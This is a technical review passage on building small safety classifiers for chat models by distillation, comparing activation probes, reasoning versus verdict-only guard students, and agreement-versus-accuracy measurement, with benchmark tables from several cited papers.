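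*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the chat model. A detector made by retraining the chat model's final layer outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the chat model's size. Anthropic then improved the probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), training one on all the layers of the chat model Claude Sonnet 4 with soft labels from a guard built on the same model. Training on soft labels is distillation in the strict sense, although hard labels from the team's synthetic data worked about as well.

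Each label covered a whole exchange, but the probe had to give a score at every token so that it could stop an answer partway through. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary cross-entropy would train the probe to score that paragraph at 0.5, because half of its labels are harmful. The team therefore averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens, giving z̄_t at token t, and weighted the loss:

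L = Σ w_t · CE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

Here y is the label of the exchange, and the sums run over its tokens. A token with an average logit of −4 gets about 1/400 of the weight of a token with an average of 2. The probe can therefore give the opening paragraph of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on the tokens that look most harmful. Averaging the logits keeps a single odd token from triggering a flag.

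The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set every classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than a separate classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and almost as well as one built on Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers, which would matter to an operator with many chemists as users. Probes that read fewer layers missed more attacks.

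Cunningham and colleagues use a probe to decide which exchanges a larger classifier should check. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor.

Long inputs are harder for probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Security experts supplied many of the labels, so these probes were not distilled from a teacher, but a distilled probe could have the same design. The team trained most of them on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that included long stretches of computer code:

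| Classifier | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, peak of a moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 11.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.2% | 55.4% | 11.4% | 3.71% |
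| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 2.04% |

The weighted error also includes tests on jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. A false alarm on ordinary traffic carries ten times the weight of a missed attack.

The first probe averages its token scores over the whole prompt, which dilutes a short attack. If 20 tokens have a logit of 5 and the other 900,000 have a logit of −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. Taking the maximum of a moving average finds the attack, but a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce a high score. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but on long prompts it still spreads the weight too widely. The fourth probe computes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average, which works much better on long prompts, both with and without an attack.

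That probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted Gemini models. Its weighted error was lower than Flash Lite's and slightly higher than Flash's, though the uncertainty is large enough that the closest classifiers could change order. Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. It had a weighted error of 2.38% but cost 22 times as much to train.

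More elaborate probes can vary how much computation they use on each text. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes one that starts with a linear score and adds more complex terms only when that score is uncertain. It often matched the F1 of the full version while using, on average, slightly more parameters than a linear probe.

A probe works only with the chat model whose activations it was trained on, so a new version of the chat model needs a new probe. The operator also needs access to those activations, which a company using a closed model through a hosted service usually doesn't have. A forum that screens its members' posts would have to run a chat model just to use a probe, and a small encoder would be much cheaper.

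## Whether to transfer the teacher's reasoning

A teacher can often write out its reasoning, called a rationale, along with its verdict. For the stolen tiger, the rationale might be that the user's question was innocent but the assistant suggested taking an animal from a zoo, which amounts to advice on theft. A student trained on such rationales might recognise a wider range of thefts than one trained only on the verdict "unsafe". But rationales are long, and a student that writes one before every verdict loses some of the speed that makes distillation worthwhile.

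### Reasoning in use or only in training

One approach is to have the student reason before it judges. This requires a model that can generate text, which rules out a plain encoder. The developer puts the teacher's rationale r before the verdict y in each training example, and trains the student to reproduce both:

L = −Σ ln P(r_t | x, r_<t) − ln P(y | x, r)

Here x is the text to judge, r_t is token t of the rationale, and r_<t is the part of the rationale before it. At inference, the student writes its own rationale and then a verdict that depends on it. The rationale has far more tokens than the verdict, so most of the training signal is about how to word the reasoning.

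The other approach is to train the student on rationales but have it give only the verdict when deployed. The developer can do this by putting the verdict before the rationale. The rationale then can't influence the verdict, but learning to write it still changes the weights that produce the verdict. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes guards from Alibaba that work this way. The first token names a risk category, and its probability serves as the score. The operator can stop there or let the guard continue with an explanation.

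A third group of guards replaces written reasoning with vectors. The guard in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) first trains on written rationales, then learns to compress them into a few internal steps that produce no text. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) distils a guard that reasons in writing into one that reasons internally. The student had a higher F1 than its teacher in two of three settings where the test data matched the training data, and in four of six where it did not. This suggests that a guard can work without written reasoning, but it doesn't show that the internal steps are needed.

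### GuardReasoner

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the student to reason before giving its verdict. They gave GPT-4o each text from four public labelled datasets, along with the correct verdicts, and asked it to write the steps leading to them. This produced 127,544 examples with 460,659 steps, or about 3.6 steps each. They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on these examples.

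GPT-4o supplied only the reasons, but about two-thirds of the examples came from WildGuardMix, so many of the verdicts were GPT-4's.

In a second stage, the team had the trained student judge each text several times. If only some of its judgements were correct, they treated the text as hard and trained the student to prefer a correct answer, with its reasoning, over an incorrect one. They gave slightly more weight to texts that the student got wrong more often.

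The largest GuardReasoner model had an average F1 of 84.09% over three tasks: judging prompts, judging responses and detecting refusals. Llama Guard 3, which has the same number of parameters, scored 63.25%. GPT-4o scored 78.62% when it reasoned before answering. That is 5.47 points below GuardReasoner, although the paper reports a gap of 5.74.

Comparisons with other guards don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because those guards had different training data. The team's ablation comes closer. These are average F1 scores for the same base models under different training:

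| Training | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, verdicts only | 74.32% | 73.61% | 78.89% |
| All four datasets, verdicts only | 74.71% | 72.74% | 67.48% |
| All four datasets, with reasoning | 81.01% | 81.94% | 83.34% |
| With reasoning and the hard-text stage | 81.98% | 82.61% | 84.04% |

Reasoning appears to add 6.3 points to the smallest model's score and almost 16 to the largest's. But the second row looks wrong, because more data should not have lowered the largest model's score by 11 points. Most of that drop was on refusals, where F1 fell from 87.65% to 56.57%, possibly because the added datasets lacked consistent refusal labels. Whatever the cause, comparing against a weak model exaggerates the benefit of reasoning.

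A developer who wants to train on rationales may need only about 5,000 examples. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained guard models on rationales from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and found that the gains levelled off beyond roughly that number.

### Harm-and-benefit trees

GuardReasoner can give a verdict that doesn't follow from its reasoning. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using a formula to compute the verdict from the rationale.

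Their rationale is a tree of the consequences of answering a prompt. It lists the people affected, the actions that could harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. Each effect has a likelihood, an extent and a label for whether it is immediate. Five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 18.5 million such features for 18,901 prompts. The team used them to train two 8-billion-parameter students, one to write the harms and the other the benefits.

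A separate formula adds up the effects:

H = Σ γ · W_action · W_likelihood · W_extent · W_immediacy

The sum runs over every effect in the tree. γ discounts delayed or beneficial effects, and benefits count as negative. The formula has 28 adjustable weights, which the team fitted to 500 labelled prompts. Suppose an immediate, highly likely, major harm adds 0.6 to the score. With a delay discount of 0.5, the same harm would add 0.3 if it came later. Under the fitted weights, a benefit counts about 8% as much as a harm.

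SafetyAnalyst had an average F1 of 81.2% on six sets of test prompts, compared with 71.7% for WildGuard and 81.6% for GPT-4. The average weights each set by its size, and SORRY-Bench contains 55% of the prompts. SafetyAnalyst led WildGuard by 17.2 points on that set, which accounts for almost all of the difference in their averages. With equal weights, WildGuard would be slightly ahead, 87.0% to 86.6%. The trees are therefore not clearly more accurate than direct verdicts.

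They are slower. SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.22 for WildGuard on the same hardware, and running its two students in parallel would only halve its time. Li and colleagues recommend SafetyAnalyst for cases where a clear account of the decision matters more than speed.

### Removing only the reasoning

Na ran the comparison that GuardReasoner lacks. He trained pairs of models on GuardReasoner's own examples, keeping the base model, data and training schedule the same within each pair. One model learned to write the rationale and then the verdicts, and the other learned to write only the verdicts. The scores are average F1 over the three tasks and three training runs:

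| Base model | Parameters | With reasoning | Verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (decoder) | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 (encoder and decoder) | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT (encoder) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The reasoning made no measurable difference on the Llama decoder. The verdict-only version also scored 6.7 points above the corresponding model in Liu and colleagues' ablation, which supports the suspicion that their comparison model was weak. Reasoning lowered T5's score by 7 points, but Na treats this as secondary evidence because generating a long text gives a model like T5 more chances to go wrong before the verdict.

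LeanGuard, in the last row, did slightly better than the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner model, which scored 82.05 in Na's tests. The two models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as in reasoning, so this shows only that a small encoder can be good enough on these benchmarks.

Na then investigated why the reasoning added so little. Regenerating the guard's reasoning and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. He also trained a probe to predict the verdict from the guard's hidden state at the end of its reasoning, then applied it to earlier points. The probe's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na concludes that the guard's verdict is effectively fixed before it generates its reasoning.

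The resampling result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because verdicts could be stable either because the reasoning is irrelevant or because it is reliable. A person who works out 17 × 24 twice should get the same answer both times, but still needs the working. The probe result favours Na's explanation. The paired training runs matter most, because they show that a model trained without the reasoning does just as well.

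The study has other limits. It is a preprint by one author, and it uses standard public benchmarks, which may be too easy for reasoning to help. Na trained each model in the Llama pair for one pass over the data, with most of its weights fixed, whereas Liu and colleagues trained all the weights for three passes. Na's reasoning model may therefore have had too little training to benefit. Na also extends his conclusion to models with 3 billion parameters, but at that size he compared the published GuardReasoner only with LeanGuard, not with a verdict-only version of the same model. He did not test the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, whose reported score of 84.09 is higher than LeanGuard's.

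*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning improves accuracy in safety detection but can reduce recall when few false alarms are acceptable. Na found a similar loss of recall at a 1% false-positive rate, although the two studies differ on accuracy.

### Does reasoning cost 100 times as much?

Na bases his figure of roughly 100 on this formula for the ratio of a reasoning guard's computation to LeanGuard's:

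(T + 1) × N_decoder / N_encoder

where T is the number of generated tokens and N is a model's parameter count. The decoder has 3.14 times as many parameters as the encoder, so with 100 generated tokens the formula gives about 317. This assumes that the decoder processes the whole input again for every token it writes.

Ordinary text-generation software avoids that work. It stores the intermediate results for the input in a cache, so each new token requires computation only for that token. If the input has n tokens, the ratio is roughly

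((n + T) / n) × N_decoder / N_encoder

With a 512-token input and 100 generated tokens, the ratio is 612 / 512 × 3.14, or about 3.8. Most of this comes from the decoder's size, because the reasoning adds only 20% to the arithmetic. Shorter inputs raise the ratio. For a 50-token input and 254 generated tokens, it would be about 19, still far below 100.

Liu and colleagues measured how much reasoning slows moderation on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. The 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner generated 254 tokens per query and took 26.55 milliseconds. The same base model without reasoning generated 19 tokens and took 8.43 milliseconds. Reasoning took only about 3 times as long per query, though it generated 13 times as many tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model took 2.6 times as long with reasoning as without it.

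Those times must be averages over many queries running together. A model of this size takes up about 2.5 GB at 16 bits per weight, and an H100 needs at least 0.7 milliseconds to read that much memory. The model has to read its weights again for each new token, so generating 254 tokens for a single query would take at least 0.18 seconds. Batching lets the H100 serve many users each time it reads the weights, but it doesn't shorten any one user's wait.

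Whether the extra processing time is acceptable therefore depends on what the operator needs. Someone labelling a large archive can probably accept a threefold increase, but in a live chat every message would have to wait for a hundred or more sequential steps. Na's concern about delay is justified, especially for his example of a robot that needs a verdict before its next movement.

### Rationales in Roblox Guard's training

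Nandwana and colleagues used rationales in a way that avoids most of this overhead. DeepSeek-R1 wrote rationales for about two-thirds of Roblox Guard's 384,233 training examples. The team varied the order of the rationale, verdict and category so that the guard did not learn to reason first every time. Their speed test allowed for only 20 output tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning in normal use.

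They then trained the same model without any rationales. Its F1 was lower on 10 of 13 tests, but the average difference was only 1.1 points. These are the largest changes in each direction, along with two tests where little changed:

| Test | With rationales | Without rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 responses | 86.0% | 81.6% |
| HarmBench | 85.7% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI moderation dataset | 70.3% | 67.0% |
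| BeaverTails | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| ToxicChat | 79.1% | 78.5% |
| SafeRLHF | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| XSTest | 86.4% | 87.6% |
| Roblox's own benchmark | 79.6% | 82.3% |

The team suggests that rationales help with cases that require more thought, and that the tests where rationales hurt performance contain more obvious violations. The team did not check this by sorting the test items by difficulty. It also reports only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

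The drop on Roblox's own benchmark suggests that complicated policies don't always require reasoning. Roblox's policy has many unusual categories, so if reasoning were always needed, rationales should have helped most there. The generated training text already covered those categories, and a student that sees enough labelled examples of a fixed policy may learn to apply it directly, however unusual the policy is.

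### New policies and policies with several conditions

Reasoning should be more useful when the guard can't have learned the rule in advance. Suppose an operator adds a rule forbidding instructions for disabling an alarm unless the user owns the building and the alarm is faulty. The guard has to identify the request, look for evidence of ownership, check whether the alarm is faulty, and combine the answers. By contrast, Na found that a single line through LeanGuard's internal representation already separated most harmful texts from harmless ones on his benchmarks. He expects reasoning to help with policies that involve several steps or conditions, but did not test any.

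The experiments in *YuFeng-XGuard* provide some evidence. One test adds rules for an online shop at run time, and another widens or narrows existing categories. The team compared their guard with Qwen3, a general model that can answer with or without reasoning first:

| Model | F1, added rules | F1, changed categories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion, no reasoning | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, reasoning | 0.92 | 0.71 |
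| Qwen3, 32 billion, no reasoning | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, reasoning | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, verdict first | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Reasoning made a far larger difference to the smaller Qwen3 than it did in any of Na's experiments. Yet YuFeng-XGuard came close to the reasoning models without writing any reasoning first. Its training included many texts paired with altered policies, some of which reversed the original verdict, and this trained it to apply unfamiliar rules. The 0.6-billion-parameter student that Alibaba distilled from it did not receive this training, so a developer can't assume that the student applies them as well. Alibaba also designed both tests, which may resemble the training data.

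*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model from the bank Capital One that is trained to write out reasoning only for hard cases. The model receives a text and a list of policies, and predicts for each policy whether the case is easy or hard.

AdaGuard first learned from rationales and verdicts written by other language models. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and learns from a numerical reward. Whenever AdaGuard chose to reason, the team also sampled a verdict from it without reasoning and compared the two. The reward was 1.5 if reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and −1.25 if it made a right one wrong. If both verdicts were right, the reward was 1.0, or 0.8 for a case the teacher models had found easy. If both were wrong, it was −0.75. In an ablation without this comparison, the guard soon reasoned about nearly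 every policy.

The main version of AdaGuard is built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google:

| Mode | F1, standard tests | F1, new policies | Time per text | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 89.8% | 86.6% | 2.64 s | 116 |
| Always reasons | 90.0% | 88.2% | 11.55 s | 1,069 |
| Chooses when to reason | 90.8% | 88.2% | 7.45 s | 669 |

When the guard always reasoned, it scored 0.2 points higher on the standard tests than when it never reasoned, and 1.6 points higher on policies it had not seen in training. The small gain on the standard tests agrees with Na's finding that reasoning adds almost nothing on familiar benchmarks. Letting the guard choose when to reason kept the full gain on new policies and took about a third less time than always reasoning, but it still took almost three times as long as never reasoning.

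Most of the benefit came from hard cases, which the team defined by how often three language models disagreed about the verdict. Reasoning raised the Gemma model's F1 on these by 7 to 9 points, both before training and after the first stage, but changed little on easy cases. Late in training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used for and made about 17% wrong, a net gain of only about 6 in 100. These verdicts were clearly not settled before the reasoning, unlike most of those in Na's resampling test.

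The team generated its new policies with the same automated process as its training data, although it kept whole categories of text separate. The reference verdicts came from language models that also wrote reasoning, which could favour a guard that reasons in a similar way. Human annotators checked the verdicts' quality, but the team has not yet tested AdaGuard on policies from a live service.

More reasoning is not always better, even for a model that receives the policy as input. Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard at three levels of reasoning effort. Its average F1 fell from 90.5% at the lowest level, where it wrote about 199 tokens, to 82.0% at the highest, where it wrote about 1,600.

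For a small student with a fixed policy, the evidence favours training on verdicts alone. The teacher can still reason while labelling the data, because that happens offline and the student receives only the verdicts. In Liu and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-4o to reason raised its average F1 from 73.72% to 78.62%, but asking GPT-4 to reason raised its average by only 0.28 points. A developer can compare the teacher's labels with and without reasoning on a gold set before paying for the longer answers.

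### What an auditor gains

A rationale can be useful even if it has no effect on the verdict. It can identify the policy rule involved and the part of the text that seems to break it, so a reviewer knows where to start checking. If the rationale relies on something that isn't in the text, the reviewer has a reason to question the verdict.

Rationales can also expose wrong labels. Liu and colleagues sampled cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with a benchmark and had them relabelled by three people who could see GuardReasoner's verdict and explanation. With the corrected labels, the largest GuardReasoner's F1 on prompts rose from 81.09% to 89.92%, while Llama Guard 3's rose only from 68.47% to 69.37%.

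This shows that people found the explanations persuasive, but it greatly overstates the gain in measured accuracy. The reviewers looked only at GuardReasoner's apparent errors, so a correction could only raise its score. They did not look for cases where GuardReasoner and the benchmark were both wrong. They had also read GuardReasoner's explanation before deciding, which may have influenced them. A fairer audit would include verdicts that matched the benchmark and have people judge the text before they see the explanation.

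An auditor can check how SafetyAnalyst reached its verdict by recalculating the score from the tree, seeing which effects contributed most, and testing what happens if a weight changes. The tree contains everything the formula used, though it doesn't explain why the student listed a particular effect. A rationale from GuardReasoner can be plausible and still omit something that affected the verdict, and one that YuFeng-XGuard writes after its verdict can't have caused that verdict.

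Most operators can save tokens by generating explanations only when someone needs them. If a guard flags 2% of messages and each explanation takes 254 tokens, explaining only the flagged messages adds about 5 tokens per message on average. When the student is an encoder, a larger model has to write the explanation. Reviewers should treat that explanation as a second opinion on the text, since the larger model has no access to the student's reasons. Kazemi Rad and colleagues warn that attackers could use explanations to learn a guard's boundaries, which is a good reason to show detailed rationales to reviewers but not to users whose messages it blocks.

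## Accuracy and coverage measured against the teacher

A developer can measure agreement by running a trained student and its teacher on the same texts and counting how often their verdicts match. This doesn't require anyone to label the texts. If the texts form a gold set, the developer can also measure accuracy by counting how often each model is right. A student can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

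### What agreement implies about accuracy

A student that agrees on 90% of texts with a teacher that is 90% accurate can be anywhere from 80% to 100% accurate. Suppose the teacher is right about 900 of 1,000 texts and the student disagrees with it on 100. There are only two possible verdicts, so exactly one of the models is right about each of those 100 texts. If the teacher got all of them wrong, the student is right about all 1,000 texts. If the teacher got all of them right, the student repeats the teacher's 100 mistakes and adds 100 of its own, so it is right about only 800.

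More generally, if the teacher's accuracy is t and the agreement rate is a, and the two add up to at least 1, the student's accuracy lies between

t + a − 1 and 1 − |t − a|

In WildGuard's audit, GPT-4 matched the human majority on response harm 82% of the time. A student that agreed with GPT-4 on 90% of those items could match the human majority on between 72% and 92% of them.

In the example of 1,000 texts, if the student's 100 disagreements were unrelated to the teacher's mistakes, 10 would fall on those mistakes and 90 on correct verdicts, giving the student an accuracy of 82%. To beat the teacher, the student needs more than half of its disagreements to fall on the 10% of texts that the teacher got wrong.

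A student can disagree with its teacher and still be right when the teacher's errors are random. Suppose the test includes 200 threats, and the teacher flags 180 of them and passes 20 for no consistent reason. The student has learned from thousands of similar labels that threats are harmful, so it flags all 200. It agrees with the teacher on 90% of the threats but classifies all of them correctly.

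Now suppose the 20 threats that the teacher passed are all veiled ("It would be a shame if your shop caught fire"), and the teacher passed veiled threats in the training data too, so the student learns to pass them. If the student also misses 20 open threats because they contain unfamiliar slang, it again agrees with the teacher on 90% of the threats, but it is right about only 80%.

Agreement with the teacher is still a useful check that training worked. But like plain accuracy, it can be high on ordinary traffic just because most messages are harmless.

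### The CPU recipe's gold set

For their August 2026 CPU recipe, da Cruz Filho and colleagues built a gold set of 6,361 English prompts, labelled without the teacher. The set has four slices, two of which earlier sections called the standard test and the adversarial test.

| Slice | Source | Prompts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | AttaQ, SALAD-Bench, SimpleSafetyTests | 1,585 | Choosing between models |
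| Standard | AILuminate, public sample | 1,176 | Main reference score |
| Adversarial | ALERT | 3,000 | Hostile phrasing |
| Harmless | Prompts held back from the training datasets | 600 | False alarms |

AILuminate is a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The team based its seven categories on the benchmark's list of hazards, which is a public standard. Every prompt in the first three slices is harmful, so false alarms can occur only in the harmless slice.

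To produce gold labels, the team mapped each benchmark's categories to its own seven and dropped the 441 prompts that fitted none of them. It did not check the mapping against human judgement. Mapping errors could change the order of the models, although the team argues that they would affect every model alike. For example, if the mapping put some violent prompts under illicit acts, it would penalise models that categorised them correctly and reward models that made the same mistake. Recall is less affected by such errors, because a prompt counts as caught whichever category the model names.

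All the scores use a threshold of 0.5. The team did not tune a threshold for each category on the development slice because that slice contains no harmless prompts. Tuning would have lowered the thresholds to catch more harm, with no penalty for the extra false alarms.

The researchers used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in each score. They drew prompts at random from the gold set, allowing repeats, until the sample was as large as the original set. They computed the score on that sample, repeated the process 1,000 times, and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. This range reflects chance in the choice of test prompts but not differences between training runs. Those differences may also matter, since TextCNN's score changed between the main results and the ablations.

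### Results for the teachers and students

The table gives macro-F1 on the three harmful slices and the false-positive rate on the harmless slice, with 95% intervals in brackets. The team lists both versions of Llama Guard 3 as teachers, although the larger version supplied nearly all the labels.

| Model | Development | Standard | Adversarial | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.545 | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) |
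| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.522 | 0.545 (0.512–0.575) | 0.598 (0.575–0.618) | 11.5% (9.0–14.0) |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.508 | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) |
| DistilBERT | 0.525 | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) |
| MiniLM | 0.532 | 0.499 (0.468–0.527) | 0.596 (0.572–0.618) | 20.7% (17.5–23.8) |
| Word counts | 0.494 | 0.529 (0.499–0.553) | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 25.2% (21.7–28.5) |
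| BiLSTM | 0.451 | 0.439 (0.409–0.468) | 0.477 (0.452–0.502) | 20.3% (17.2–24.0) |
| TextCNN | 0.435 | 0.451 (0.420–0.479) | 0.502 (0.475–0.526) | 20.8% (17.7–24.5) |

Macro-F1 measures how well a model names the right category. For an operator that only blocks or passes prompts, it matters more how often the model flags a harmful prompt at all. The team reports this for three models, pooling the 5,761 prompts in the harmful slices. The last two columns follow from its counts:

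| Model | Harmful prompts flagged | Recall | Harmless prompts flagged | Accuracy, all 6,361 prompts | Accuracy, harmful and harmless weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4,241 | 73.6% | 29 | 75.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 4,078 | 70.8% | 23 | 73.2% | 83.5% |
| DistilBERT | 4,442 | 77.1% | 62 | 78.3% | 83.4% |

DistilBERT flagged 201 more harmful prompts than its teacher, so it must have caught at least 201 that the teacher missed. Its accuracy is also 2.7 points higher, but 91% of the prompts in the gold set are harmful, which favours a model that flags readily. When harmful and harmless prompts are weighted equally, the teacher scores a point higher.

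The comparison also depends on the threshold. DistilBERT catches more harmful prompts than its teacher and raises about twice as many false alarms, perhaps only because its category weights make it flag prompts on weaker evidence. To find out which model better distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, the developer would have to raise DistilBERT's thresholds until it flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts, then compare recall.

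Given the totals, DistilBERT and its teacher could agree on anywhere from 51% to 97% of the harmful prompts. The team doesn't report the actual figure, so it is unclear whether DistilBERT misses the same prompts as its teacher or different ones. This matters to an operator who plans to use both models, because harmful prompts that both miss will go undetected.

With recall of 70% to 77%, each of these models missed roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts. More than half of those prompts come from the adversarial subset, so recall on plainly worded requests may differ.

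### Which differences hold up

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues claim that their intervals support the Qwen2.5 student raising fewer false alarms than both Llama Guard models. The intervals do support this for the 1-billion-parameter model, whose interval starts at 9.0%, well above the student's upper limit of 5.3%. But the student's interval and that of the 8-billion-parameter model, which is the actual teacher, mostly overlap.

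That difference amounts to six prompts, 23 against 29. Both models judged the same 600 prompts, so a better test would be McNemar's exact test, which uses only the prompts that one model flagged and the other passed. The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the teacher had also flagged all 23 prompts that the student flagged. If the teacher had passed one of them, the p-value would rise to 7%.

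The teacher's false-positive rate is also somewhat uncertain. The team recorded 6.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B when comparing candidate teachers but 4.8% in the main results, and doesn't explain the difference. The safest reading is that the student is about as good as its teacher at not flagging harmless prompts.

On the standard slice, the teacher scores 0.056 higher than DistilBERT. Their intervals overlap slightly, but the gap would be about 2.5 times its standard error if the two scores were independent. DistilBERT is therefore probably worse than its teacher at naming the category of a clearly worded harmful prompt, as are the Qwen2.5 student and MiniLM.

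On the adversarial slice, DistilBERT leads its teacher by 0.030, or about 1.8 standard errors. This is suggestive but not conclusive, and the team says only that the encoder matches the teachers. Bootstrapping the difference between the two models on the same resampled prompts would give a clearer answer.

The smallest student that matched the teacher on adversarial text was MiniLM, which is about 360 times smaller. The team's conclusion goes further, describing students between 16 and roughly 2,000 times smaller as matching the teachers. The students at the smallest size, TextCNN and BiLSTM, scored 0.502 and 0.477 against the teacher's 0.588, with intervals that don't come close to overlapping.

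The word-count model beat every neural student on the standard slice, and this result is harder to dismiss. The gap between it and the teacher there is small enough to be due to chance. The team included the word-count model as a minimum standard and wrote that any learned model that fails to beat it "has not earned its complexity".

Part of the reason may be how the team weighted the rare categories. The word-count model used "balanced" weights, which normally means the full ratio of texts outside a category to texts inside it, while the neural networks used the square root of that ratio. If the word-count model did use the full ratio, it would flag a text for self-harm when at least 1.3% of similar training texts had that label, compared with about 10% for the neural networks.

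Flagging prompts this readily does little to lower a model's score on a slice with no harmless prompts. Training DistilBERT with the same balanced weights would show how much of the word-count model's lead on the standard slice comes from the weighting.

### Results by category

A macro-F1 near 0.5 is an average of categories that the models detect fairly well and categories that they mostly miss. These are the F1 scores on the standard slice:

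| Category | Prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 1B | Qwen2.5 | DistilBERT | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.610 | 0.698 | 0.703 | 0.668 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.634 | 0.463 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.762 | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.616 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.366 | 0.424 |
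| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.407 | 0.419 | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.366 | 0.354 | 0.323 | 0.296 |

The Qwen2.5 student and DistilBERT have almost the same macro-F1, but their scores fall furthest below the teacher's in different categories. Qwen2.5's largest gap is on self-harm (0.142), and DistilBERT's is on harmful advice (0.107). A mental-health service would have good reason to prefer DistilBERT, although these scores are rough because each category has only 76 to 300 prompts.

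The teacher and students all detect harmful advice poorly, with an F1 of about 0.20 and a recall near 0.14 over the whole gold set. They usually labelled these prompts safe or classed them as illicit acts. The team's category includes bad medical, legal and financial advice, which the AILuminate standard calls specialised advice, and any other harm delivered as advice. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the category's definition is at fault, because an 8-billion-parameter guard and a 4-million-parameter network fail on it in the same way.

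Every student learned the category from the same teacher, which weakens that argument. If the teacher rarely assigned the category, students of all sizes would rarely assign it too. Comparing slices gives better support. The 76 harmful-advice prompts in the standard slice seem to be what remained of 100 specialised-advice prompts after the team excluded 24 about elections, so they should contain none of the extra material. The teacher's F1 on them is 0.416, about twice the figure for the whole gold set, so the models probably do worst on the extra material.

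The team proposes to restrict the category to specialised advice and to classify advice on committing an act under the category for that act. This would probably help, but the teacher's score of 0.416 is still among its three lowest. The two encoders scored about 0.3 on the same prompts, so they appear to have problems beyond the teacher's.

The pattern is different for hate and defamation, where the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard scored 0.634, the larger version scored 0.513 and its students scored between 0.463 and 0.482. A smaller model did much better on the same prompts, so neither the definition nor the student's size fully explains the low scores. The teacher's labels are a more likely cause, although the smaller Llama Guard could also have scored higher by flagging too readily, which this slice doesn't penalise. A developer could label a sample of hateful and harmless texts with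 both guards and check the results by hand before choosing a teacher for this category.

When the models misclassify a harmful prompt, they usually pass it as safe rather than flag it under the wrong category. They most often miss hate and defamation, followed by illicit acts. Lowering the thresholds for those two categories would catch some of the missed prompts but also cause more false alarms.

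### Losses hidden by an average

HarmAug's DeBERTa student has a higher average F1 than its teacher, Llama Guard 3, but it doesn't score higher on every dataset. Lee and colleagues report two slightly different sets of teacher scores, one in their main results and one in an appendix. The ranges after the student's scores are standard deviations over three training runs.

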